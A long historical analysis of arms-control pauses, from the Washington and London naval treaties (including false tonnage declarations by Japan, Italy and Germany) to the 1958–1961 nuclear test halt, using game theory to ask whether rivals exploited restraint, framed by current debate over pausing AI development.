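# Historical moratoria and test bans: when rival powers exploited them and when they honored them

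## What counts as exploiting a pause

States have several times agreed to stop or limit work on a dangerous technology while a rival could have carried on. In 1922 the leading naval powers capped their fleets of battleships. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961. From 1963 onward the same three powers accepted a series of treaties banning some or all nuclear tests. A 1972 treaty outlawed biological weapons, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret program to make them. Scientists have also held back without a government telling them to. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced from different organisms.

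People disagree about what this history shows, and the disagreement has sharpened with proposals to pause the development of artificial intelligence. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace their industry. Euronews asked whether Beijing would slow down too in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, as Germany did under the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, takes the opposite view in its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty against superintelligent AI. It argues that governments already know how to solve problems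 of this kind, and its precedents include the 1922 naval treaty and a 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests.

Both sides can be right about their own examples, since a list of broken treaties and a list of signed ones address different questions. Neither list shows whether a rival gained an advantage *because* the other side stopped. Judging that requires clear definitions of a few terms.

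### The terms

Imagine two rival states, Arden and Brell, both with nuclear weapons.

A *moratorium* is a declared temporary halt to an activity, often without a treaty. For example, a state might announce that it will explode no nuclear device for two years. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, describes moratoria as voluntary and politically rather than legally binding, but adds that most states treat their own as if they were legal duties. A state can revoke its moratorium at any time. Because a moratorium is usually one government's own act, it seldom includes a way to check compliance.

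A *test ban* is a rule, usually in a treaty, that forbids some or all nuclear test explosions. For example, Arden and Brell might sign a treaty that bans explosions in the open air but allows them in tunnels. Many arms agreements are much weaker than a ban. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties that keep a technology from spreading, treaties that ban a weapon, and treaties that allow a weapon but limit its numbers. The naval agreements were mostly of the last kind.

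*Unilateral restraint* means that one side stops or limits itself without a matching commitment from its rival, as when Arden cancels its next ten tests and Brell promises nothing. *Mutual restraint* means that both sides do so, by treaty or by parallel declarations, as when Arden and Brell each cancel ten tests in speeches on the same day. People arguing about pauses often confuse the two. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, one speaker keeps proposing a pause that would bind both America and China, and the other keeps denouncing a unilateral one. The satire is unfair to more careful opponents, who doubt that China would keep a mutual agreement. Still, the confusion matters for reading history, because a rival's indifference to a one-sided halt is poor evidence of how it would act under a treaty with inspectors.

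*Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping a commitment. For example, Brell's instruments pick up a tremor in Arden's hills, and Brell's analysts work out whether it was an earthquake or a bomb. If the instruments leave doubt, the parties may want an *on-site inspection*, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the suspected place. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute and a London research centre, detection has to come early enough for the other parties to respond. Detection does not have to be certain, because a government that cheats can never be sure of going unseen. That doubt deters some cheating, but verification does little against a government that does not mind getting caught.

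Four more terms describe what can go wrong. A *violation* breaks the text of a commitment still in force, as when Brell signs the open-air ban and then sets off a bomb above its own desert. *Circumvention* means gaining what a rule was meant to prevent while staying within its text. For example, a treaty caps each navy at ten battleships, and Brell builds twenty ships that each weigh one ton less than the treaty's minimum for a battleship. *Breakout* means leaving a limit, lawfully or not, and moving ahead before rivals can respond, as when Brell gives the notice that the treaty requires and then fires thirty tests in a month from shafts it dug while the ban was in force. Cleobury raises this worry about moratoria in particular, since a state could quietly build up its capacity to test while intending to revoke its promise.

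*Exploitation* is the broadest of the four. It means that a rival gains relative advantage because the other side held back. For example, Arden stops testing, Brell carries on, and Brell's warheads overtake Arden's. Exploitation is judged by results, so this counts even if Brell broke no promise, which is a separate legal question.

### Why rivals race when both would rather stop

Suppose Arden and Brell each choose once between holding back and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The points below are invented, and more points are better.

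| | Brell restrains | Brell races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden restrains** | Arden 3, Brell 3 | Arden 0, Brell 4 |
| **Arden races** | Arden 4, Brell 0 | Arden 1, Brell 1 |

If Brell restrains, Arden gets 3 points for restraining too and 4 for racing ahead alone. If Brell races, Arden gets 0 for restraining and 1 for racing. Racing earns Arden one more point whatever Brell does, so even a sincere assurance from Brell would not remove the temptation. Brell faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or wicked. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither has a way to stop the other from racing ahead alone.

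Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) applied it to armed rivals and focused mainly on the 0, the payoff for being exploited. A state that could absorb a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, but a state that one surprise could ruin has to arm at the first ambiguous sign.

Officials do not always consider every combination of choices. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The writer considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building. He found that if both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, and he favoured building the railway. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

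The sums change when the two rivals face each other year after year. If Brell cheats in the first year, it gets 4 points instead of 3. If Arden notices and races from the second year on, Brell gets 1 point a year instead of 3, so after two years it has 5 points rather than the 6 it would have had by honoring the pause. If Arden takes longer to notice, Brell keeps getting 4 points a year until it does. This is why Jervis thinks cooperation can be rational in a game that is repeated indefinitely, but not in one played only once.

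The incentives change if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, as it might be if the weapon is nearly as dangerous to its maker as to the enemy, or if the lead is too short to use. Arden now prefers to hold back if Brell does, because 3 beats 2, but it still prefers to race if Brell races, because 1 beats 0. Neither side would start a race for advantage, only out of fear that the other will race. Jervis takes this version from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts eat well, but a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to go after a rabbit himself.

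Let *p* be the probability Arden assigns to Brell restraining. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to Arden, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is worth more when *p* is above one half, so Arden holds back if it thinks Brell is more likely than not to do the same. If Arden can raise its worst outcome from 0 to 0.5, say by keeping its laboratories staffed and ready during the pause, the threshold drops to one third. In the original table, racing is worth 1 + 3*p* and restraint 3*p*, so racing is better for Arden whatever the value of *p*.

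The difference affects what verification has to do. In the stag hunt, inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, they must also detect cheating soon enough, and trigger a strong enough response, to remove the incentive to cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligent AI would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because even the winner would risk war and losing control of what it had built. That holds only if the governments concerned see the risks the same way.

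Both tables are crude. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that games like these are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Real governments can hold back partially, and they see at least some of what the other side is doing. A foreign ministry and a defence ministry in the same capital may value the same outcome differently. The two sides are also rarely symmetrical, since a state that is behind may gain far more from a halt by the leader than the leader gains from a halt in return. The tables help sort motives, but they cannot predict whether a given pause will hold.

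### Three questions for every case

People who accuse a rival of exploiting a pause tend to conflate several claims, so it helps to consider each one separately.

1. Did anyone break a commitment?
2. Did the rival gain relative advantage?
3. Did the other side's restraint cause that gain, or would it have happened anyway?

Whether a rival violated a pause depends on what it promised and what it did, so a rival that promised nothing cannot have violated it. Any advantage it gained depends on the gap between the two sides. If Brell agreed to a test ban with Arden and then secretly ran ten tests that all failed, it committed ten violations and gained no advantage. Even ten successful tests may leave Brell far behind if Arden began with a long lead.

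The third question is the hard one because answering it means working out what Arden would have done in the months it held back. Test schedules, budgets and plans from before the pause are the best evidence, but secretive states may withhold them for decades. Dodge and Hochberg describe one way restraint could do the damage. In their account, arms treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they limited, while an adversary willing to cheat went on learning. This is plausible, but they name no weapon for which it happened, and it could happen only where the compliant side would otherwise have run useful experiments.

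A power can break its promise and gain an advantage without exploiting the pause. If Arden and Brell both promise to stop testing torpedoes, and Brell keeps testing in secret, Brell may have the better torpedo within two years. But if Arden had already closed its torpedo range the year before to save money, and had no plans to reopen it, Brell would have gained the same advantage without the pause. If Arden had instead had a working range and a full schedule of tests, Brell's advantage would have depended on the pause, and Brell would have exploited it. This would be true even if Brell had never promised to stop testing, though it would then have committed no violation.

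Versailles, the pessimists' favourite example, is strong evidence about what happens when nobody enforces a treaty, but rather weak evidence about what happens when both sides stop. Germany broke the treaty and gained by it, but the disarmament clauses bound Germany and set no matching ceiling on Britain or France. Those two fell behind because they neither enforced the treaty nor armed in time, which is Dodge and Hochberg's own complaint about them.

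### Which cases to compare

A case is useful here only if a rival could have continued the paused activity and enough documents are public to judge what it did. The naval treaties, the 1958 nuclear test halt, the Soviet biological program, the later test bans, the recombinant DNA pause and several one-sided halts all qualify. This report deliberately includes both notorious failures and long successes, so the proportion of successes among its cases does not show how often pauses succeed in general.

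McDonnell (2023) chose cases similarly in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for CNA, an American research organisation. He started with every significant US attempt to cooperate with a great-power rival on nuclear security, then selected one success, one immediate failure and one agreement that worked for a while before collapsing. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) asks the same twelve questions about each of four cases, all of them violations or alleged violations: Germany after Versailles, a Soviet radar that broke the treaty on missile defences, Iraq, and North Korea. That selection is sensible for a study of how to respond to cheating, but it is not evidence that states usually cheat.

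Memory is biased in the same direction, because a broken treaty leaves behind a crisis and usually a few memoirs, while a year without a bomb test gives historians little to write about. The opposite error is also possible, since some apparent compliance may be undetected cheating. Cleobury points out that it is hard to know whether the states that declared a moratorium on making uranium and plutonium for weapons have stopped. A lack of detected violations is much better evidence of compliance when the banned act is a nuclear explosion than when it is something a few dozen people could do indoors.

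## Building around agreed limits and then leaving: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Battleships fall between those two. A hull more than 200 metres long takes years to build and cannot be hidden, but an observer on shore cannot tell whether the ship will weigh 35,000 tons or 42,000. From 1922 to 1936 the leading navies accepted limits that depended on ships' weight, which each navy learned mainly from its rivals' own declarations.

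The limits came out of a conference that opened in Washington in November 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan had fought on the same side in the First World War but were now building or planning battleships against one another. France and Italy, with smaller fleets, joined the talks.

### What the treaties limited and what they left free

The five powers capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and set a separate cap for aircraft carriers. Tonnage here means displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. These ceilings come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

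| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American figure | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre (barrel width) of more than 16 inches. The powers also agreed to a building holiday, under which none would lay down a capital ship (start building its hull) until November 1931, with a few named exceptions. Naval Gazing (2018), an enthusiast's blog, describes the bargain behind those exceptions. Japan kept its new battleship Mutsu, the Americans finished two more of their own, and Britain, which had none under construction, was allowed to build two.

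In the western Pacific, the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to add to their bases and fortifications. That froze American defences in Guam and the Philippines, and it made the lower ratio easier for Japan to accept.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each power would report the dimensions and "standard displacement" of a replacement capital ship or carrier when it laid the ship down and again on completion. Standard displacement was the weight of the ship with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Any of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them on two years' notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936.

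The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a navy could build, as long as each ship stayed within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It also did not limit small aircraft carriers, because only ships over 10,000 tons counted as carriers.

Delegates at Geneva tried to fill the gap in 1927 and failed, but a second conference, at London in 1930, produced a treaty. Naval Gazing (2019) attributes this success to the delegates' determination not to repeat Geneva and to the collapse of the world economy, which had left every treasury short of money. The London treaty extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and brought carriers of every size under the cap. Britain, the United States and Japan, but not France or Italy, also accepted ceilings on smaller warships. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the figures.

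| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |
| Total | 526,200 tons | 541,700 tons | 367,050 tons |

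Japan's total came to 69.75 percent of the American one, just under the 70 percent its naval staff had wanted. The Americans also made a concession on timing. They planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and agreed not to complete three more before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until the first of those was completed, Japan's 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers would be 72 percent of the American 150,000.

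Only the United States, Britain and France signed the third treaty, in March 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains no ratios. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Each party had to send the others a ship's particulars four months before laying it down. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that exceeded the limits, the parties could also depart from them after giving notice and consulting.

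### Building what was still allowed

After 1922 the competition moved to cruisers. Navies built them up to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the type became known as the treaty cruiser. France and Japan in particular used the lack of limits on the total tonnage of cruisers and submarines to make up for their inferiority in capital ships, according to the summary of Pen & Sword's naval history *Warships After London*. This was mild circumvention, and it was foreseeable, because the French had refused an American proposal in 1922 to extend the ratios to smaller ships.

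Navies also treated the ceiling as a target, which hurt Britain more than anyone. The Admiralty thought it needed seventy cruisers to police the empire. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, points out that Britain could not afford seventy of the maximum size, and once rivals had big cruisers, small ones looked inadequate. British negotiators spent much of the next decade trying to lower the size limit.

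Japan designed warships to fall just outside the treaty limits. In 1929 it laid down the carrier Ryujo, planned at about 8,000 tons to escape the carrier cap, but the 1930 treaty extended the cap to smaller carriers before the ship was finished. The 1930 treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan responded by designing torpedo boats under that weight with the armament of a much larger vessel. One of them, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, within weeks of entering service. The navy then had to check its other recent designs for the same fault.

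Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it built the four ships of the Mogami class as light cruisers, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. After the treaties lapsed, it replaced these with ten 8-inch guns per ship. The guns were legal at every stage, and Japan ended up with four more heavy cruisers than the 1930 treaty would have allowed.

The Americans did something similar when they turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, as the Washington treaty allowed. They could not get the ships down to the 33,000-ton maximum for such conversions, but listed both at 33,000 tons anyway. To justify the other 3,000 tons on each ship, they relied on a clause that let a power add that much protection against aircraft and submarines to existing ships.

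### False weights

Japan, Italy and Germany all declared false weights for ships over the limit, which was an unambiguous violation.

| Ships | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachi class, Japanese heavy cruisers | 10,000 | 11,000 to 13,000 | 10 to 30% |
| Mogami class, Japanese cruisers | 8,500 | 14,000 (American estimate, 1942) | 65% |
| Zara class, Italian heavy cruisers | 10,000 | about 11,500 | about 15% |
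| Littorio class, Italian battleships | 35,000 | over 40,000 | about 15% |
| Scharnhorst class, German battleships | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck class, German battleships | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

The Mogami figure probably exaggerates the cheating, because it comes from an American recognition manual, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), which describes the ships after Japan had rebuilt them with the heavier guns. Japan's carriers Soryu and Hiryu are a better example. Japan listed each at little more than 10,000 tons, but each weighed over 50 percent more than that. The treaty also capped total carrier tonnage, so all of the hidden weight was over Japan's allowance.

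Britain learned by luck how much the Italian cruisers really weighed. In 1936 an explosion of petrol vapour damaged Gorizia, one of the Zara class, and the ship put in at Gibraltar for repairs. The British dockyard there could work out its weight once it was in dry dock.

Germany came to the naval treaties late. The Versailles Treaty had restricted it to a small fleet of small ships, and in June 1935 Britain agreed to replace those limits with a ratio. The *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (Battleship Bismarck Website, 1935) allowed Germany 35 percent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, and a higher share in submarines. In November 1935 the German naval attaché in London told the Admiralty that the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau were 26,000 tons each (Warshipsresearch, *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau*, 2025).

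A German navy memorandum from February 1938, the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), lists true figures beside false ones. It gives only one figure each for length and beam, which anyone could check from a good photograph, but two for draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline. A heavier ship sits lower in the water, so to hide 6,700 tons of the Bismarck's weight, the navy also had to understate her draught by 79 centimetres. For a planned class of 56,200 tons, officers were still considering whether to declare 46,850, 45,000 or 43,000. One department advised against exceeding whatever figure Britain, Russia or Japan was about to publish, in case others blamed Germany for an arms race.

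The Anglo-German notes of 1935 covered the ratio between the two fleets. The 35,000-ton limit on a single battleship came in a second Anglo-German agreement in July 1937, a year after Germany had laid down Bismarck. That agreement also required Germany to report its ships' particulars, and it allowed departures from the limits only with notice to Britain. Weapons and Warfare calls Bismarck a flagrant breach of the Anglo-German agreement, but it is not obvious which promise the ship broke.

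Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, did not contest the violation at his trial after the war. In Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946), he explained that Germany expected to have very few battleships and wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible. He said that designers who had not built a heavy warship for many years kept adding bulkheads, which increased the weight. He also maintained that Germany stayed within its total allowance until the war, and the tonnage figures roughly support this. Thirty-five percent of Britain's 525,000 tons is 183,750. The four battleships actually displaced 146,000 tons in total, which left 37,750 for three older armoured ships with a declared weight of 10,000 tons each. Germany therefore cheated on the size of its ships without exceeding its share. However, Raeder had every reason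 to make the breach sound technical, and design problems do not explain why the navy sent London false numbers.

Some officers in British naval intelligence doubted the German figures by early 1937, according to Weapons and Warfare, but proof came only later, from captured files. The transcript on PHDN (1945), a French history site, shows that prosecutors read the two columns of figures aloud at Nuremberg on 27 November 1945, four years after Bismarck sank.

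Better spying on governments would not have revealed the true weight of their warships. During the 1930 talks, British codebreakers could read most of Japan's diplomatic traffic and learned a good deal about what terms Tokyo would accept. But a ship's true weight was recorded in drawings that ambassadors did not need to see.

### Leaving on two years' notice

Japan followed the treaty's rules when it left. On 29 December 1934, its ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, gave the required written notice. In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito set out Japan's objection to the ratio system and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

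The Americans accepted that Japan could legally leave the treaty. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, acknowledged that any nation may decline to renew a treaty and expressed regret. In a telegram that month, among the records of the U.S. Department of State, an American diplomat argued against punishing Japan for using a legal right. He thought Japan had acted illegally by breaking a different treaty, the one on China.

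The decision grew out of a split in the Japanese navy that dated from 1922. *Lying to Ourselves* describes two camps of officers, a "treaty" faction and a "fleet" faction led by Admiral Kato Kanji. The fleet faction resented the ratio as a humiliation, and by 1934 it had won. The navy may also have wanted to leave because its new ships were secretly thousands of tons over their declared weight, and without a treaty it would no longer have to declare their weight.

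Design work on a giant battleship started as soon as Japan had decided to leave. This too was lawful, because the Washington treaty banned building such a ship but not designing one. Both treaties expired on 31 December 1936, and in November 1937 the naval yard at Kure laid down Yamato. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, far more than any battleship then afloat, and had guns of just over 18 inches.

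Japan made extensive efforts to hide the ship, and they worked surprisingly well given that its outline had leaked before work began. U.S. Naval Institute (1937) reprinted a newspaper report from that March of rumours in Washington naval circles that Japan would build one or two battleships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The rumours were right about the guns but badly wrong about the weight. According to a history that NavWeaps quotes, American intelligence officers did not have a good idea of the true size until early 1944, and a prisoner confirmed it that September.

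After Japan refused to disclose its plans, the remaining treaty powers lawfully used the clause on countries outside the treaty in 1938 to raise their own limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The new limit matched the rumoured size of Japan's ship rather than the actual size of the one at Kure. Britain did not want to build ships that large. When Italy joined the 1936 treaty in December 1938, Britain assured the Italians that it would not build above 40,000 tons unless another European country did, as the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) reported.

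Breaking out of the treaties gained Japan rather little time. The two years' notice applied to everyone, and Britain made better use of it. British yards laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaties expired, and the Americans started one in late October, about a week before Japan started Yamato. Japan's advantage was in the size of its ships, because its rivals had designed theirs to a limit that Japan had dropped.

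Britain's good faith put it at a disadvantage in one respect, the size of its battleship guns. To have ships ready on time, the Admiralty had to order guns before it knew whether Japan would accept the 14-inch limit. It ordered 14-inch guns, and Japan then refused the limit. The Americans had waited, and in March 1937 they chose 16-inch guns. Germany was already giving Bismarck 15-inch guns, which Raeder testified was a response to new French ships. The five British battleships built with 14-inch guns kept them throughout the war. This is the closest the naval record comes to exploitation in the strict sense, because Britain held back, others did not, and Britain had the weaker gun as a result. Even so, this did not require any rival to break a promise about guns.

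### How far the democracies built below their limits

The United States built fewer cruisers than the naval treaties allowed by its own choice. No treaty limited cruiser numbers in the 1920s, yet the country built them slowly until Congress approved fifteen in 1929. According to Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, some limits in the 1930 treaty were higher than what the powers then had. American heavy cruisers were one example. President Herbert Hoover (1929–1933), who hoped for further disarmament and faced a collapsing budget, postponed ships that Congress had already authorised.

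Franklin Roosevelt first funded naval construction as unemployment relief, setting aside $238 million from a public works fund in June 1933 for thirty-two warships. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 then authorised the navy to build up to full treaty strength over the following years, though Congress still had to vote the money each year. This was the first time the United States had decided to build the full fleet the treaties allowed, twelve years after the Washington treaty and nine months before Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

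Britain's problem was partly its official assumption, from 1919 to 1932, that the armed forces need not expect a major war for ten years. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981), British yards completed only 10,665 tons of warships in 1933, and the average for those years was barely above 30,000. The 1930 treaty counted a new cruiser as worn out after twenty years, a destroyer after sixteen and a submarine after thirteen. By a rough calculation, Britain needed about 30,000 tons a year at those rates to maintain its full allowance, not counting carriers. The average was therefore about enough for a fleet of mixed ages, but Britain had many destroyers from the First World War, which the treaty counted as worn out after only twelve years, and they were all due for replacement at once.

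The treaty did constrain Britain, limiting the replacement cruisers it could complete by the end of 1936 to 91,000 tons, on top of those it was already building. When the government finally wanted to rearm, the tonnage under construction rose from 139,300 in January 1935 to 659,000 in March 1939. By then the country had lost shipyards. The Naval Institute's article emphasizes the decline of merchant shipbuilding after the First World War, which no naval treaty had limited.

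### Who gained

The claim that the treaties weakened the democracies depends on ships and bases they would otherwise have built. That excludes cruisers in the 1920s but includes battleships, because the treaty cancelled some that were already under construction. The United States gave up thirteen unfinished capital ships, two of which became carriers, and Japan gave up six. If both countries had finished these ships, the American lead would have grown.

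It was also unclear whether Japan could have kept up afterwards. When the talks began, Japan had 55 percent of America's capital ships and an economy 18 percent the size of America's, according to exl.pages.dev's *Washington Naval Treaty*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The treaty let it have 60 percent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, concluded at the time that limits on his own fleet were worth accepting if they cut the American one, which threatened Japan more, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Kato Kanji, his aide in Washington, shared this fear of American industry but thought that war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan should prepare for it without restrictions.

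Critics and defenders of the treaties can both use Katō Tomosaburō's reasoning. Critics can argue that if the treaty spared Japan a race it would have lost, then Japan benefited and the United States gave up its strongest advantage. Defenders reply that a race would have left Japan weaker relative to the United States, but with a bigger and more modern fleet than it had under the treaty, and would have made both countries poorer. They can add that, apart from the hidden tonnage, Japan stayed close to its 60 percent ceiling for fourteen years.

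The disagreement is about how much the United States would have built without the treaty. Congress was already reluctant in 1921 to pay for the battleships under construction, and over the next decade it funded few cruisers even though it was free to build more. This suggests that the United States would have built slowly and half-heartedly in an open race in the 1920s, not at the wartime pace of 1943 that critics tend to imagine. Japan would still have struggled to win, but it might well have exceeded the 60 percent of American capital ship tonnage that the treaty allowed it. The treaty therefore looks like a fair bargain for the United States, though this judgment depends on a guess about what Congress would have voted if an actual race had alarmed it.

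In early 1939, two years after the treaty promise not to fortify the western Pacific had lapsed, the House of Representatives refused the money to improve Guam's harbour. Congress did not want to pay for such work even when the treaty no longer forbade it. This weakens what looks like a stronger grievance, that the promise left Guam and the Philippines exposed when war came.

Dodge and Hochberg's worry about lost learning fits this case better than most. A country that builds no battleships for a decade loses the skill to build them, and Raeder's account of his designers describes this loss. But the holiday applied both to Japan, which completed no new battleship between 1921 and 1941, and to the United States, which completed none between 1923 and 1941. Japan put its effort into what the treaties did not limit, including training, which American officers were free to pursue just as hard.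 *Lying to Ourselves* describes Japan's relentless training in night fighting and naval aviation, which helped it at Pearl Harbor and in the year that followed.

Japan could not match American shipyards once they were working at full capacity. From 1941 to 1945 it added 171 major surface warships, about a third of the American number, by the count in Weapons and Warfare. *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on prewar American intelligence assessments, found that analysts misjudged Japanese technology and tactics but judged Japan's industrial weakness accurately. Japanese admirals recognized this weakness too. When Congress voted enormous sums for the navy in 1940, the prospect of falling hopelessly behind pushed them closer to striking first.

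## Preparing during a pause and resuming first: the nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961

No treaty created the nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961, so a power could leave it without the two years' notice that the naval treaties required. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while their diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban. On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and the first new Soviet test took place on 1 September. By then the United States had dismantled much of what it needed to resume its own tests.

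### How the halt began

Radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a halt, partly because he thought it would improve America's image. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, opposed it. He and senior Pentagon officials thought the country had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

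The Soviet government acted first, announcing on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. The timing suited it well because it had just finished a test series and the Americans were about to begin a long one in the Pacific. The Soviet series had included a trial of a much more efficient hydrogen bomb, which *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes. The United States could either cancel tests it had already prepared or take the blame for continuing, and both it and Britain continued testing.

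According to records published by the State Department, a US working group set up in January 1958 could not agree whether a test halt would leave the country better or worse off militarily. The group did predict how a halt would affect the weapons laboratories, according to a collection of nuclear documents hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. If the staff thought the halt was temporary, they would keep working and build up a backlog of designs to test when it ended, but if they thought it was permanent, the weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly.

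Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could monitor a ban, so he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put the question to a conference of scientists, which met in Geneva that summer. On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The halt would begin on 31 October, when treaty negotiations would open.

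The nuclear powers rushed to test before the deadline. They carried out more than a hundred tests in 1958, compared with twenty in 1955, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, part of an online biography of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, six months after it had stopped. The Americans fired their last shot on 30 October. The Soviets fired two more on 1 and 3 November, after the negotiations had opened, and then stopped too.

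### What each side had promised

The promises changed several times, and much of the later argument about bad faith depends on which one was in force.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | No promise | No tests if the other nuclear powers also stop |
| Late August 1958 | No tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also stops; possible extension year by year | Agrees to talks from 31 October, but not to a halt |
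| 7 November 1958 | Considers itself released by the two late Soviet shots, but will hold off for the time being | No new promise |
| August 1959 | No tests before the end of the year | No tests unless the Western powers resume |
| 29 December 1959 | Free to resume, but will announce it beforehand | As before |

None of the Soviet tests in the autumn of 1958 broke a promise. The Soviet pledge in March to stop testing depended on the other nuclear powers stopping too, and they had not. Khrushchev had accepted 31 October only as a date for talks, as John Foster points out in the foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, an official American history. Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, is not sympathetic to the Soviet position.

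From the end of 1959, the two governments observed the halt on different terms. The Americans had promised only to give notice before resuming tests, while the Soviets had promised not to resume first. Neither had promised not to prepare for tests, and neither had the right to check whether the other was preparing.

France made the Soviet condition harder to interpret. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four times by the end of April 1961. France was an American ally, but it took no part in the Geneva talks and had not promised to stop testing. The Soviet Union could have said that the first French test ended its pledge, but it kept observing the halt. On 15 May 1961 it threatened to resume if France continued, and on 21 June Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would test again as soon as the United States did. That September the acting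 American negotiator, Charles Stelle, noted that France had not tested since the May threat, according to a chronology in the ICAAD collection.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The scientists who met at Geneva in 1958 looked at four ways to detect a distant test: sampling the air for debris, recording pressure waves, recording tremors in the ground, and picking up the electromagnetic pulse. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

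The main difficulty in monitoring underground tests is distinguishing them from earthquakes. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so each reduction in the yield that a network must detect adds many more tremors for analysts to identify.

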